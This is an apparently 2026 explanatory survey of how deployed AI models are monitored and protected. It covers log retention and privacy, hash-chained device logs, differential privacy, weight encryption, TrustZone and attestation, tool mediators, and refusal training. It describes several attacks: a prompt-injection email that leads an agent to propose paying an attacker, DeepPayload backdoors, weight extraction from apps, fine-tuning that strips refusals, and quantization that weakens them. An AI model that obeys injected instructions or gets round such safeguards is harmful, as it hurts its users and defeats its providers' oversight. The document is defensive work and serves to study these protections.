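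Moonshot denied copying Claude for its Kimi K3 model and credited its own architectural work, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*, which added that nobody had independently audited Anthropic's figures for Moonshot. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Alibaba had no comment in June, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond in September. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the US had no evidence for its accusations and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

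The US agencies support Anthropic's general account, naming five of the laboratories it accused and adding a sixth, the less familiar StepFun. However, they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A provider's logs cannot settle this disagreement, because they record what a laboratory collected and not how much its model improved as a result.

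### The costs of keeping prompts

The logs that expose abuse also contain everyone else's conversations, and thieves, courts and staff can all gain access to them.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but anyone who found it earlier could have read the chats.

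Courts can stop a provider from deleting its logs. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because it kept no such records for them. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September, and the court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

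Providers' staff can read some conversations too. Anthropic allows a small group of approved reviewers to see conversations that its systems flag for potential serious harm, or that a customer asks it in writing to examine. The reviewers' software prevents copying and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. Even so, staff may see information about people who never chose to deal with the company. According to Anthropic, the requests that Chinese laboratories relayed to Claude included working passwords for a Russian government database and the names and email addresses of hundreds of Xiaomi users.

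Deleting logs sooner reduces all three risks. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Anthropic keeps flagged exchanges from its commercial products much longer, and their safety scores longer still. It also offers some customers zero data retention, which *API and data retention* now calls a "legacy" arrangement. It still keeps classifier results for these customers.

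| Arrangement | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default abuse logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Left out of abuse logs, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, flagged exchanges | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not stored after the reply, except to comply with law or combat misuse |
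| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 30 days, even for zero-retention customers |

The last row reflects a change that took effect on 9 June 2026. The software vendor IntuitionLabs notes that the change applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic argued that espionage and data extortion can be detected only when classifiers can analyse many requests together. For example, in an investigation the month before the change, Anthropic found a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions the company does not serve, and that used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

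Customers with sensitive data therefore face a trade-off. A short retention period limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, but it also means the provider cannot go back and read last month's requests when it discovers a new kind of attack.

### What nobody sees at the edge

A model on a device can run without sending anything to its provider. If the device is offline, nobody else can monitor the model either. The developer of an openly downloadable model may not know how many copies are running.

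A log on the device solves only part of this problem. Suppose a criminal group uses 1,000 laptops to write variants of the same scam, and each laptop produces three emails about an unpaid invoice. A cloud provider could compare all 3,000 emails and find the common template, but each laptop's log contains only three fairly ordinary messages, too few to reveal the pattern.

Distillation is also easier to conceal, because a laboratory that can download a model needs no fraudulent accounts to copy it.

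### Local logs chained by hashes

A device can at least keep a log that is difficult to rewrite later. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function converts text of any length into a short fixed-length value, and a good one makes it impractical to find two texts with the same value. The logging software combines each new entry mᵢ with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the second entry in a three-entry log, h₂ changes. Since h₃ depends on h₂, it changes too and no longer matches the stored value.

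A hash chain by itself doesn't stop a device owner from altering the log, because the owner can edit an entry and then recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the device has to put a copy of the latest hash where the owner cannot alter it. It could send the hash to an employer's server every hour. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so this takes 768 bytes a day, and the hashes don't disclose the prompts. If the employer later inspects the device, changes to entries covered by the last hash sent will show, but the owner can still rewrite anything logged since then. A device without a connection could have its security chip sign the hash together with a counter that only increases, which would expose an attempt to restore an older log.

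*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes another way to protect log entries made before a device is compromised. The device and a trusted server start with the same secret key. For each entry, the device uses the key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Malware that takes over at entry 500 gets only the current key and can't work out the earlier ones, so it can't forge entries 1 to 499 without the server noticing. The method works less well against the device's owner, who may have copied the first key.

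None of these methods makes the device record an exchange. Malware that controls the operating system can stop the logging software before using the model, and an owner can run the weights in a program that keeps no log. Hash chains are therefore most useful for investigating an accident or a break-in on a device whose owner wants a reliable record. Microsoft notes that evidence of where files came from also helps investigators reconstruct which model acted on which data, and under which policy.

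### Forwarding logs to a company's monitoring system

An employer can recover part of the cloud's ability to compare activity across machines by having every laptop or appliance send its log entries to a central server. If one stolen password leads to similar searches on 40 machines, the security team can see the connection. Devices that go offline can store entries and send them later, which delays detection.

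Some cloud-based products already collect records from users' machines. Anthropic's Compliance API captures transcripts of local sessions in apps such as Claude Code and stores them for six years by default. Those apps send prompts to a cloud-hosted model, but an employer could collect a local model's exchanges in much the same way.

An employee with administrator rights can turn off the log-forwarding program. The server can detect that a laptop has stopped reporting, but not whether someone disabled the program or closed the lid. If the employee installs a second model without permission, its use isn't logged, and the laptop keeps reporting as usual. The server's administrators can also delete records, which are then lost unless a separate team keeps a copy.

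Forwarding full conversations to the employer creates the same privacy problems as a cloud log. A company can reduce these problems by forwarding only filter scores, times and tool names, and leaving the text on the device until there is a reason to investigate. However, it would then miss attacks that are recognisable only from their wording, such as the invoice scam.

### User reports

The simplest substitute is a button that lets users report a bad answer. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app.

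Reports can uncover problems that no classifier was built to detect, such as a summary that changes the dose of a medicine, but only when someone notices the problem and objects to it. A person who gets help with fraud from a model has no reason to complain. The recipient of a fraudulent message might complain, but usually won't know which model wrote it.

A developer needs the prompt, the answer and the model version to reproduce a fault, so the app should show users what it will send and let them remove private details. A user can keep a fault off the record by not reporting it, and an app developer can do so by not passing complaints on to the model's maker. One person with many accounts can also file false reports that make a minor fault look widespread.

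### Aggregate statistics with noise

A model's maker may only need to know how many devices have a problem. Even totals can reveal personal information, however. If a total is 41 with one person's phone and 40 without it, anyone who knows both numbers knows that person's answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S,

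Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is 0, the data have no effect, so the result is completely private but useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but provide less privacy.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 phones blocked a fraud-related request today, and the true number is 200. Each phone sends its true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer with probability 25%, so nobody can be sure whether a particular phone that sent "yes" blocked a request. A phone that blocked a request is three times as likely to send "yes" as one that didn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

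On average, the company receives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 9,800 = 2,600 yeses. If no phone had blocked anything, it would expect 2,500. Each phone that blocked something raises the expected total by 0.5, so the company divides the difference of 100 by 0.5 to estimate that 200 phones did. The estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of about 87.

The company could get a much more accurate estimate by collecting the true answers, counting them, and adding noise once to the total. With the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. But users would have to trust the company's server with their true answers.

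*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a Google system for studying how people use AI without showing analysts individual records. Phones encrypt data and upload them to trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas whose memory the main operating system cannot read. Only approved processing steps can decrypt the data. A language model sorts each item into a category, another program counts the items in each category and adds noise, and analysts see only the noisy totals. Google applied the system to Recorder, its voice-recording app for Pixel phones, to learn which topics people's transcripts covered. Because the data leave the phone, privacy depends on the hardware and the published code as well as on the noise.

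*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, presents a method for studying chatbot conversations. The method groups similar conversations and uses differential privacy to select keywords for each group. A language model then describes each group from its keywords alone.

These methods can detect a broad change, such as a sudden rise in fraud-related requests after an update, but they are much worse at finding a small coordinated group. If a million phones randomise their own answers as in the example, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 870, so 50 phones working together would be indistinguishable from noise. Adding noise only to the total could make a group of 50 detectable in the count, but the company still wouldn't know which phones to investigate, because differential privacy is designed to prevent it from identifying them.

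Repeated reports weaken the protection. If a phone answers the same question daily for 30 days, the values of ε add up, and the limit on the change in probability rises from a factor of 3 to a factor of 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. Designers therefore have to restrict how often each phone contributes.

A phone's owner can decline to take part or send false answers. In the example, 100 phones that always answer "yes" would raise the estimate by about 150, almost as much as the true total.

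## Protecting the model file with encryption, trusted hardware and attestation

Filters, quotas and logs on a device fail once someone copies the weights and runs them in other software. A company that wants to prevent this has to keep the weights secret, even from the person who holds the device. It also has to keep them intact, because an attacker who edits the weights changes the model's behaviour while the app looks the same. If a developer bundles an openly downloadable model, the weights don't need to be secret, but they still have to reach users unaltered.

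### From download to memory

The weights are exposed in several places on their way to producing an answer.

| Where the weights are | How an attacker can copy them | How an attacker can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Request the same file, or download the app that contains it | Swap the file on the server or on an unprotected connection |
| Storage | Read the file with administrator rights, or take it from an unencrypted disk | Replace the file or edit a few bytes |
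| Memory | Read the memory of the program that runs the model | Overwrite values after the program has checked the file |
| Processor | Measure power use or emissions and infer what the chip is computing | Disturb the hardware so that it makes errors |

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in phones, argues that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device, not just the file the developer ships. For example, an encrypted connection keeps strangers from altering a download, but the device's owner is the intended recipient and gets a perfect copy.

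Chrome's developers do not try to hide a model's weights, but they do care where the model came from. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* say that preventing users from seeing the weights is "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs". If Chrome can verify a model's origin, for instance because its Component Updater delivered the file, the guidelines treat the model as being as safe as the rest of Chrome's code.

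### How many models are unprotected

Many app developers have not encrypted their model files. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone could download the app, unpack it and take the model.

*SoK*, a survey of model theft by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), used the same tool on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. It found 16,500 models, of which 49% were readable. Many apps share models, and of the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 34% were readable. The share of readable models rose over the four years studied.

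The most recent study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,137 of Apple's own model files from its operating systems, counting copies for different devices separately. It found readable weights in 368 of them, or 32%. The three studies counted different things, so the lower figure for Apple is not evidence that protection has improved. Most of the models were also small, built for tasks such as recognising faces or sorting text messages, and a language model would be more valuable to a thief.

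### What encryption on disk achieves

Encryption makes a copied model file useless without the key, and decryption takes little time. One small computer decrypted an 8-gigabyte language model in 0.9 seconds. Deciding where to put the key is harder, because the app needs it to run the model. Nayan and colleagues note that some developers shipped the key inside the app, where an attacker could find it. A server can instead send the key after the user logs in, which stops a thief who has only the file.

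Ordinary inference software can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into memory first. Sun and colleagues built a tool that exploits this by inserting code into a running app, checking large blocks of memory just before the app releases them, and saving a copy of any model it finds. They got encrypted models to run in 29 apps and extracted them from 18 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). One app had encrypted its models twice, but this didn't protect them because the app had to remove both layers before using them.

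This attack takes much more work than unpacking an app. Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten newer models and did not recover a complete copy of any of them. Some apps blocked the inserted code, and others required a local bank account or phone number before they would run the model. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the tool failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial, so they extended it to recover missing information from the running app. Encryption on disk therefore makes it much harder to steal thousands of models automatically, but gives little protection against someone who wants one particular model and controls a device that runs it.

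### Changing a model without stealing it

An attacker can change a model's predictions with a very small edit to its file. iPhones verify their Apple-signed system volume at start-up, but according to Agyemang and colleagues, the system doesn't check individual files again when it uses them. On a virtual iPhone whose restrictions they had removed, they changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts the user's interactions. The prediction flipped for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. They saw no sign that the system detected the change.

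The attacker in this test already controlled the phone and could have changed almost anything else. On an unmodified iPhone, even malware with administrator rights cannot write to the sealed volume, but Apple delivers some models as separate downloads stored outside that volume.

On Android, an attacker can also modify an app and offer it in another app store. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a method that adds a backdoor to a finished model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the change. The method worked on 54 of 116 real apps.

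The developer can sign a hash of the weights, and the app can detect such changes by recomputing the hash before loading them. Malware that controls the operating system can remove this check, so the check works best in software that the system verifies at start-up. The signature also has to cover the files used with the weights. In another study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, researchers compromised 82% of 320 apps by altering images before they reached the model, without changing the model. An attacker could similarly leave a language model's weights alone and edit the instructions that the app puts before every prompt.

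### Running the whole model in TrustZone

To keep the weights from someone who controls the operating system, a device needs a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area like the one Google's Recorder study used on servers. Many phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few approved programs. The hardware blocks the normal world from reading secure memory, even if malware has taken over the normal operating system.

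*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs an entire language model in the secure world. The design assumes that the attacker controls the normal operating system, every app, and any peripheral that can read memory directly. It relies on the hardware, the secure operating system and the program that runs the model being trustworthy, and it does not cover side-channel attacks or physical attacks on the memory chips. It therefore aims to protect the model against malware and against owners who unlock their phones to control the operating system, but not against someone with laboratory equipment.

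The weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage. The key that decrypts them is itself encrypted with a second key, which the hardware protects. Only the secure operating system can use the second key, and it gives the model's key only to the program that runs the model. That program also compares the weights it receives with stored checksums, so the normal operating system can't substitute an altered file.

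The first difficulty is memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight needs about 8 gigabytes, and phones have at most 24. Reserving 8 gigabytes permanently would leave too little for other apps, but claiming it only when needed makes the user wait. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions of memory, so the phone first has to move other apps' data to free one, which took up to 4.2 seconds. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, and the phone also had to read and decrypt the model file. In total, the user would wait 11.6 seconds before the model began to process the prompt.

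The second difficulty is that the AI chip usually belongs to the normal world. Processing a 512-token prompt without the chip took 164 seconds. Moving the chip's whole driver (the software that operates it) into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines of code there, any of which could contain a flaw, and each switch between worlds would take 32 milliseconds.

### How TZ-LLM reduces the delay

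A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM starts computing with the first layer while it loads and decrypts the later ones. After the reply, it releases memory starting with the last layer. The early layers can then stay in memory for the next prompt, and the protected memory remains one continuous block.

Wang and colleagues leave the AI chip's scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver. To the secure world, they add a driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts protected jobs and waits for them to finish. Before giving the chip access to secure memory, this driver waits for any normal-world job to end. It also checks that it prepared each protected job and that the jobs arrive in the right order.

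Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on sets of chat, summarising and phone-operation prompts.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TrustZone version, without the AI chip | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer with long prompts, several times as long with short ones | 1.3–4.9% slower |

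Protection barely slows the model once it starts generating text. The added wait before that depends on how the phone would otherwise handle the model. If the phone would have kept it in memory all day, users who ask short questions will notice the longer wait. The tests ran on a development board with a fast solid-state drive, so the wait could be longer on a phone with slower storage. Other programs also slowed down by up to 6.7% while the model was processing a prompt.

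TZ-LLM protects the company that owns the weights more than it protects the user. An ordinary app sends the prompt and receives the reply, so malware that controls the phone can read both. The design could also give a company the protected program it needs to enforce a quota or a filter against the device's owner.

### Protecting only part of a model

Many earlier designs avoid the memory problem by keeping only the most sensitive part of the model in the secure world. ShadowNet, for example, sends the large matrix multiplications to the phone's ordinary graphics processor and keeps the steps between them in the secure world. It disguises the weights before they leave. In simplified form, it replaces a table of weights W with

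W′ = PDW

Here D multiplies each row by a secret number and P shuffles the rows. The graphics processor multiplies W′ by the input x, and the secure world reverses the shuffle and the scaling to recover Wx. ShadowNet also adds random noise.

According to Wang and colleagues, later researchers found that attackers can defeat such disguises using public models. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it slightly, so the private weights remain close to the public ones. Suppose a row of the public model is (1.1, 1.9) and the private version is (1.0, 2.0). Multiplying the private row by a secret 3 gives (3.0, 6.0), which has nearly the same proportions as the public row. An attacker can match the two rows and estimate the multiplier. Real rows contain thousands of numbers, so false matches are unlikely.

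A newer design, TEESlice, separates the model's private parts from its public ones during training. Only parts that reveal nothing private leave the secure world. However, the developer has to change and retrain the model, whereas TZ-LLM works with existing models.

Partial protection also takes a lot of work to set up. Nayan and colleagues got ShadowNet to work on the models its creators had used, but could not test it on the models they had collected from real apps. To protect another model, a developer has to choose how to disguise it, split it, generate separate weights for the secure part, and write one program for the secure world and another for the normal world. For language models, TZ-LLM looks like the better approach, since it leaves no readable weights outside the secure world and its measured overhead is moderate.

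### Attestation, step by step

A company that sends encrypted model weights to someone else's machine has to decide whether to send the decryption key too. Attestation lets the company check which software the machine is running before it decides.

1. The machine measures its software. As it starts up, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A security chip adds each hash to a hash chain like the one used for logs: R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program)). Software can extend the chain but cannot set its value to a number of its choice.
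2. The chip signs the measurement. This works like a login with a hardware key, except that the chip signs the measurement along with the random number from the company's server, called the verifier. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old report from before a change.
3. The verifier checks the report. It uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and it compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
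4. The verifier releases the decryption key. The protected program has created its own pair of keys and included the public one in the signed report. The verifier encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the approved program can read it.

If a device's owner patches the program to remove its filter, the program's hash changes, the measurement no longer matches an approved value, and the verifier doesn't release the decryption key. An honest customer who installs a firmware update before the company has approved it is also denied the key, so the company has to keep its list of approved measurements up to date.

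A measurement identifies software but can't show that the software is free of flaws. If an attacker takes over an approved program while it is running, the measurement from start-up stays the same. Attestation also has to be combined with isolation. Microsoft warns that without protection along the whole path, including the AI chip and its driver, a machine's administrator may be able to read the weights after the approved program has decrypted them. A cloud server can also use attestation to prove to a user which software will handle a prompt.

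### Keys on a lease

A machine's firmware can change after it passes attestation. Microsoft therefore proposes releasing weights, credentials and data on a renewable lease. The machine has to keep supplying fresh evidence, and the lease expires when that evidence no longer matches the approved state.

For example, a factory computer might get a 24-hour lease on the model at 9:00. If someone installs unapproved firmware at 10:00, the computer can keep using the model for up to 23 hours before its renewal fails. A one-hour lease would reduce that to less than an hour, but a two-hour network failure would also stop the model on computers with approved firmware.

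A lease only works if the protected software deletes the key and the decrypted weights when the lease expires. It can't recover weights that an attacker has already copied. Microsoft also suggests tying each credential to an approved machine and a limited set of actions, so that someone who steals one can't use it to extract large amounts of data.

### Trusting the machine and trusting the file

Attestation covers only the machine, so Microsoft also requires provenance, which is evidence of where the files came from. Without it, a hospital's server could pass attestation and then load a model with a backdoor.

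A signature on the model shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since. Microsoft points out that the signature may not show whether the machine that built the model was secure. If an intruder controlled that machine, the developer could unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Microsoft would therefore have the build machine supply attestation evidence too, and would continue this chain back to hardware the verifier accepts.

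The same rules apply to other files that shape the model's behaviour, such as tool descriptions and indexes of searchable documents. Approved versions come from a trusted build system. If somebody edits a file on site, the change shows up as a difference from the approved measurement instead of being accepted as the new baseline. However, knowing a document's provenance is not enough to establish that it is safe for a model to read, because a trusted source can publish a page that contains malicious instructions.

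### Physical attacks

TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may recover the weights. In a cold-boot attack, for example, a thief restarts the device or cuts its power and reads the data before it fades. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware with encrypted memory to solve this.

Other attackers measure the device from outside. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* describes an attack that monitors power use during inference on the Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The attack succeeded in up to 96.7% of cases in a closed-world setting, where the model normally comes from a set the attacker has studied, and up to 87.5% in an open-world setting. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reports practical limits on such attacks, based partly on tests with a commercial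 AI chip.

Language models are harder targets because they have billions of weights. Wang and colleagues knew of no public report of anyone using a side channel to steal a language model's weights from a device. Their system reveals the sizes of the model's parts and how long each job takes, which could help an attacker work out the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

Microsoft recommends physical controls against attacks that attestation measurements cannot detect. A hospital can lock its server room to keep out thieves, but this doesn't help a model provider worried about the hospital itself, because the hospital has the key.

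### Devices without suitable hardware

Most app developers cannot use a design like TZ-LLM today. On a typical phone, the manufacturer decides which programs may run in TrustZone, so a developer can't add one through an app store. *THEMIS* cites the difficulty of supporting other companies' models and limited adoption on phones as obstacles to using trusted hardware widely. Confidential virtual machines, which some servers use to isolate a whole operating system, were not available on phones when Wang and colleagues wrote.

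A developer without trusted hardware can still encrypt and sign the file. The developer can also add a watermark, a hidden change to the weights that makes the model give a particular answer to a secret input. A developer who suspects that a competitor's app contains the stolen model can try the secret input there, without seeing the weights. *THEMIS* describes a tool that app stores could use to watermark finished models, and it worked on 327 of 403 Android apps. The method was tested on image models, and it can only help prove a theft after it has happened. The tool first had to make read-only models writable, which shows that a read-only format does not prevent tampering.

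### Misusing a model without seeing its weights

Hiding a model's weights, even perfectly, does not stop an attacker from using the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the code an app uses to call its model and generates scripts that let an attacker run that code. It can get around licence checks, and it reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. A device's owner could try the same approach with a model in TrustZone. The secure program could check which app is calling, but an owner who controls the normal operating system can imitate an authorised app.

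The owner can also save the answers and use them for distillation, and there is no gateway to detect the pattern. Unless the protected program enforces a quota, one laptop could produce as many answers in a day as the university researchers collected from OpenAI's o1.

A third party can also misuse the model through a prompt injection in a web page or email. Microsoft notes that protected memory keeps the machine's administrator away from the weights but doesn't restrict what a manipulated model does through the interfaces it is allowed to use. If an agent has permission to send email, a prompt injection can make it send out a stolen document, even if the program is approved and the machine passes every check.

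## Limits on what the model can do and what it has learned

An app's developer can limit the damage from a prompt injection by restricting which actions the model's output can trigger. The model's developer can limit the model itself by training it to refuse some requests or by keeping some knowledge out of it. All of these limits work on a device without a network connection.

### A mediator between the model and its tools

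An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short text naming an action and its arguments, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount. Microsoft recommends treating the call as a proposal and putting a mediator between the model and its tools. The mediator is ordinary code, not a second model, so the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same decision. It works in four steps.

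1. It looks for the action on a list of permitted actions and rejects anything else. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends starting with an empty list, so that developers have to permit each action deliberately, preferably for a single task.
2. It checks the arguments, such as the recipient and the amount.
3. It checks how often the agent has already taken this action.
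4. If the proposal passes, it supplies the credential that the tool needs. The model never holds the credential, so a malicious message can't trick the model into revealing it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. The rules allow one payment per request, of up to $200, to a payee the user has already saved. The email contains an $84 bill and a hidden instruction to send $150 to another account first. The model follows the instruction and proposes the $150 payment. Payments are an allowed action and the amount is below the limit, but the recipient is not a saved payee, so the mediator refuses the payment and does not release the bank credential. The model then proposes paying $84 to the electricity company, and that payment goes through.

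The check on the recipient provides most of the protection here. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a similar case from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for attacks on agents, in which the agent pays the attacker first and the bill second. A limit of one payment with no check on the recipient would have allowed the payment to the attacker and blocked the one for the bill.

Some actions, such as opening a factory valve, are too serious to leave to such rules. Microsoft wants these to require independent approval or a physical interlock. Code should decide when to ask a person, because a prompt injection could make the model treat approval as unnecessary.

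### Tests of mediation with small models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested mediators with two open models small enough for a laptop, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, file deletion and the settings of industrial machinery. In 156 attacks on each model, the smaller one proposed the attacker's action 64% of the time and the larger one 84%. The strictest mediator, which permitted only what the user's current task required, let the attacker's action through in 1.3% of attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% of attacks on the larger one.

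Defences that rely on the model gave uneven results. A warning in the prompt reduced the share of attacks that the larger model obeyed from 86% to 55%, but the smaller model's share only fell from 67% to 65%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector cut the share to 0% for the larger model, which was better than the mediator achieved, and to 12% for the smaller one. However, the attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to their target bypassed 12 published defences, most of them over 90% of the time. More persuasive wording doesn't weaken a mediator's rules.

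The rules must be well designed. The researchers collected 33 working variants of their attacks, using tricks such as adding a second recipient or writing a file path that leads outside the permitted folder.

| Mediator | Attack variants it would allow, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools only | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Thorough checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the current task | 1 |

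Strict rules also block some legitimate work. CaMeL, an earlier system that enforces rules on tool calls, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection.

A mediator can also restrict where data goes. The one in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) fixes each tool's destination when the developer registers the tool, so the model cannot redirect a message to an attacker's server. It also searches the tool's arguments for protected information, but it can miss a paraphrase. An agent forbidden to send a patient's diagnosis could still describe the illness in other words.

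### Untrusted output and sandboxes

Chromium's guidelines apply a similar principle to all output, including text that never becomes a tool call. Developers must assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. A browser therefore can't make a suspicious page safe by having a model summarise it, because the summary is as untrustworthy as the page.

Chromium requires some of the code that handles a model's input and output to run in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions. Code that interprets complicated model output must be sandboxed unless the model can return only simple data, such as a list of numbers. Code that reads images, audio or video for the model must be sandboxed too, because an attacker can use a malformed file to exploit a bug in that code and take over the program. The input rule doesn't apply to a model that only splits plain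 text into tokens.

A sandbox and a mediator stop different attacks. If a photo contains data that crash the image decoder and run the attacker's code, the sandbox keeps that code away from the user's files. If the photo shows a sign that reads "email this album to the following address", the decoder works normally and only the mediator can stop the email.

### What mediation misses

A mediator has nothing to check when the text itself is harmful, because the model can produce the text without using a tool. For example, someone who asks a model for a fraudulent invoice can copy it from the screen.

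It also misses harmful actions that the rules allow. In the payment example, an attacker who changed the amount on the bill from $84 to $190 would get the higher payment approved. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker, and the strictest mediator still let attacks succeed in 23% of cases. The successful attacks included saving false reports in a permitted file and sending permitted emails that contained a phishing link. None reached the researchers' threshold for severe harm, and more checks on arguments would not have stopped them.

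In the simulation, asking a person to review actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the remaining harm by 62%. Without a mediator, an attacker could keep sending requests until the reviewer approved one by mistake. A cap on approval requests per task prevents this. The simulated reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so the 62% figure may not hold for real people.

A device owner can modify the mediator, but usually has little reason to, because it protects the owner's money and files. Malware that controls the operating system is a bigger problem, so Microsoft wants trusted hardware to protect the mediator and its credentials.

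### Refusal training and why it comes off

The usual safeguard against harmful text is trained into the model. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This makes a refusal the most likely reply to such requests, but most of what the model learned earlier remains in its weights, including the knowledge needed to answer.

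Anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. People have published thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. Even training for a harmless purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can accidentally weaken its refusals.

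Refusal training still applies whenever the model is used as shipped, including by web pages, ordinary apps and people who borrow the device. It doesn't stop an owner or thief who extracts the weights and retrains them. A cloud provider avoids this problem by keeping the weights to itself, and if it offers customers a retraining service, it can inspect their training data and the retrained model.

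### Whether compression weakens refusals

Developers usually test a model at full precision and then ship a 4-bit copy. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) checked whether the copies still refused harmful requests, using 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers held up or fell only slightly while refusals dropped by 11 to 68 percentage points. A company that tested only answer quality could have shipped any of these ten without noticing the drop in refusals.

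Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression can make a model more cautious. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts written to get past refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports the opposite change in Qwen2.5-7B, which refused fewer harmful medical requests after compression but kept most of its medical accuracy.

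| Model | 4-bit method | Change in harmful requests the model declined, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −68 | Kadadekar |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −23 | Kadadekar |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −12 | Kadadekar |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT4 | −7 | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Default of mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers | +10 | Kaya |

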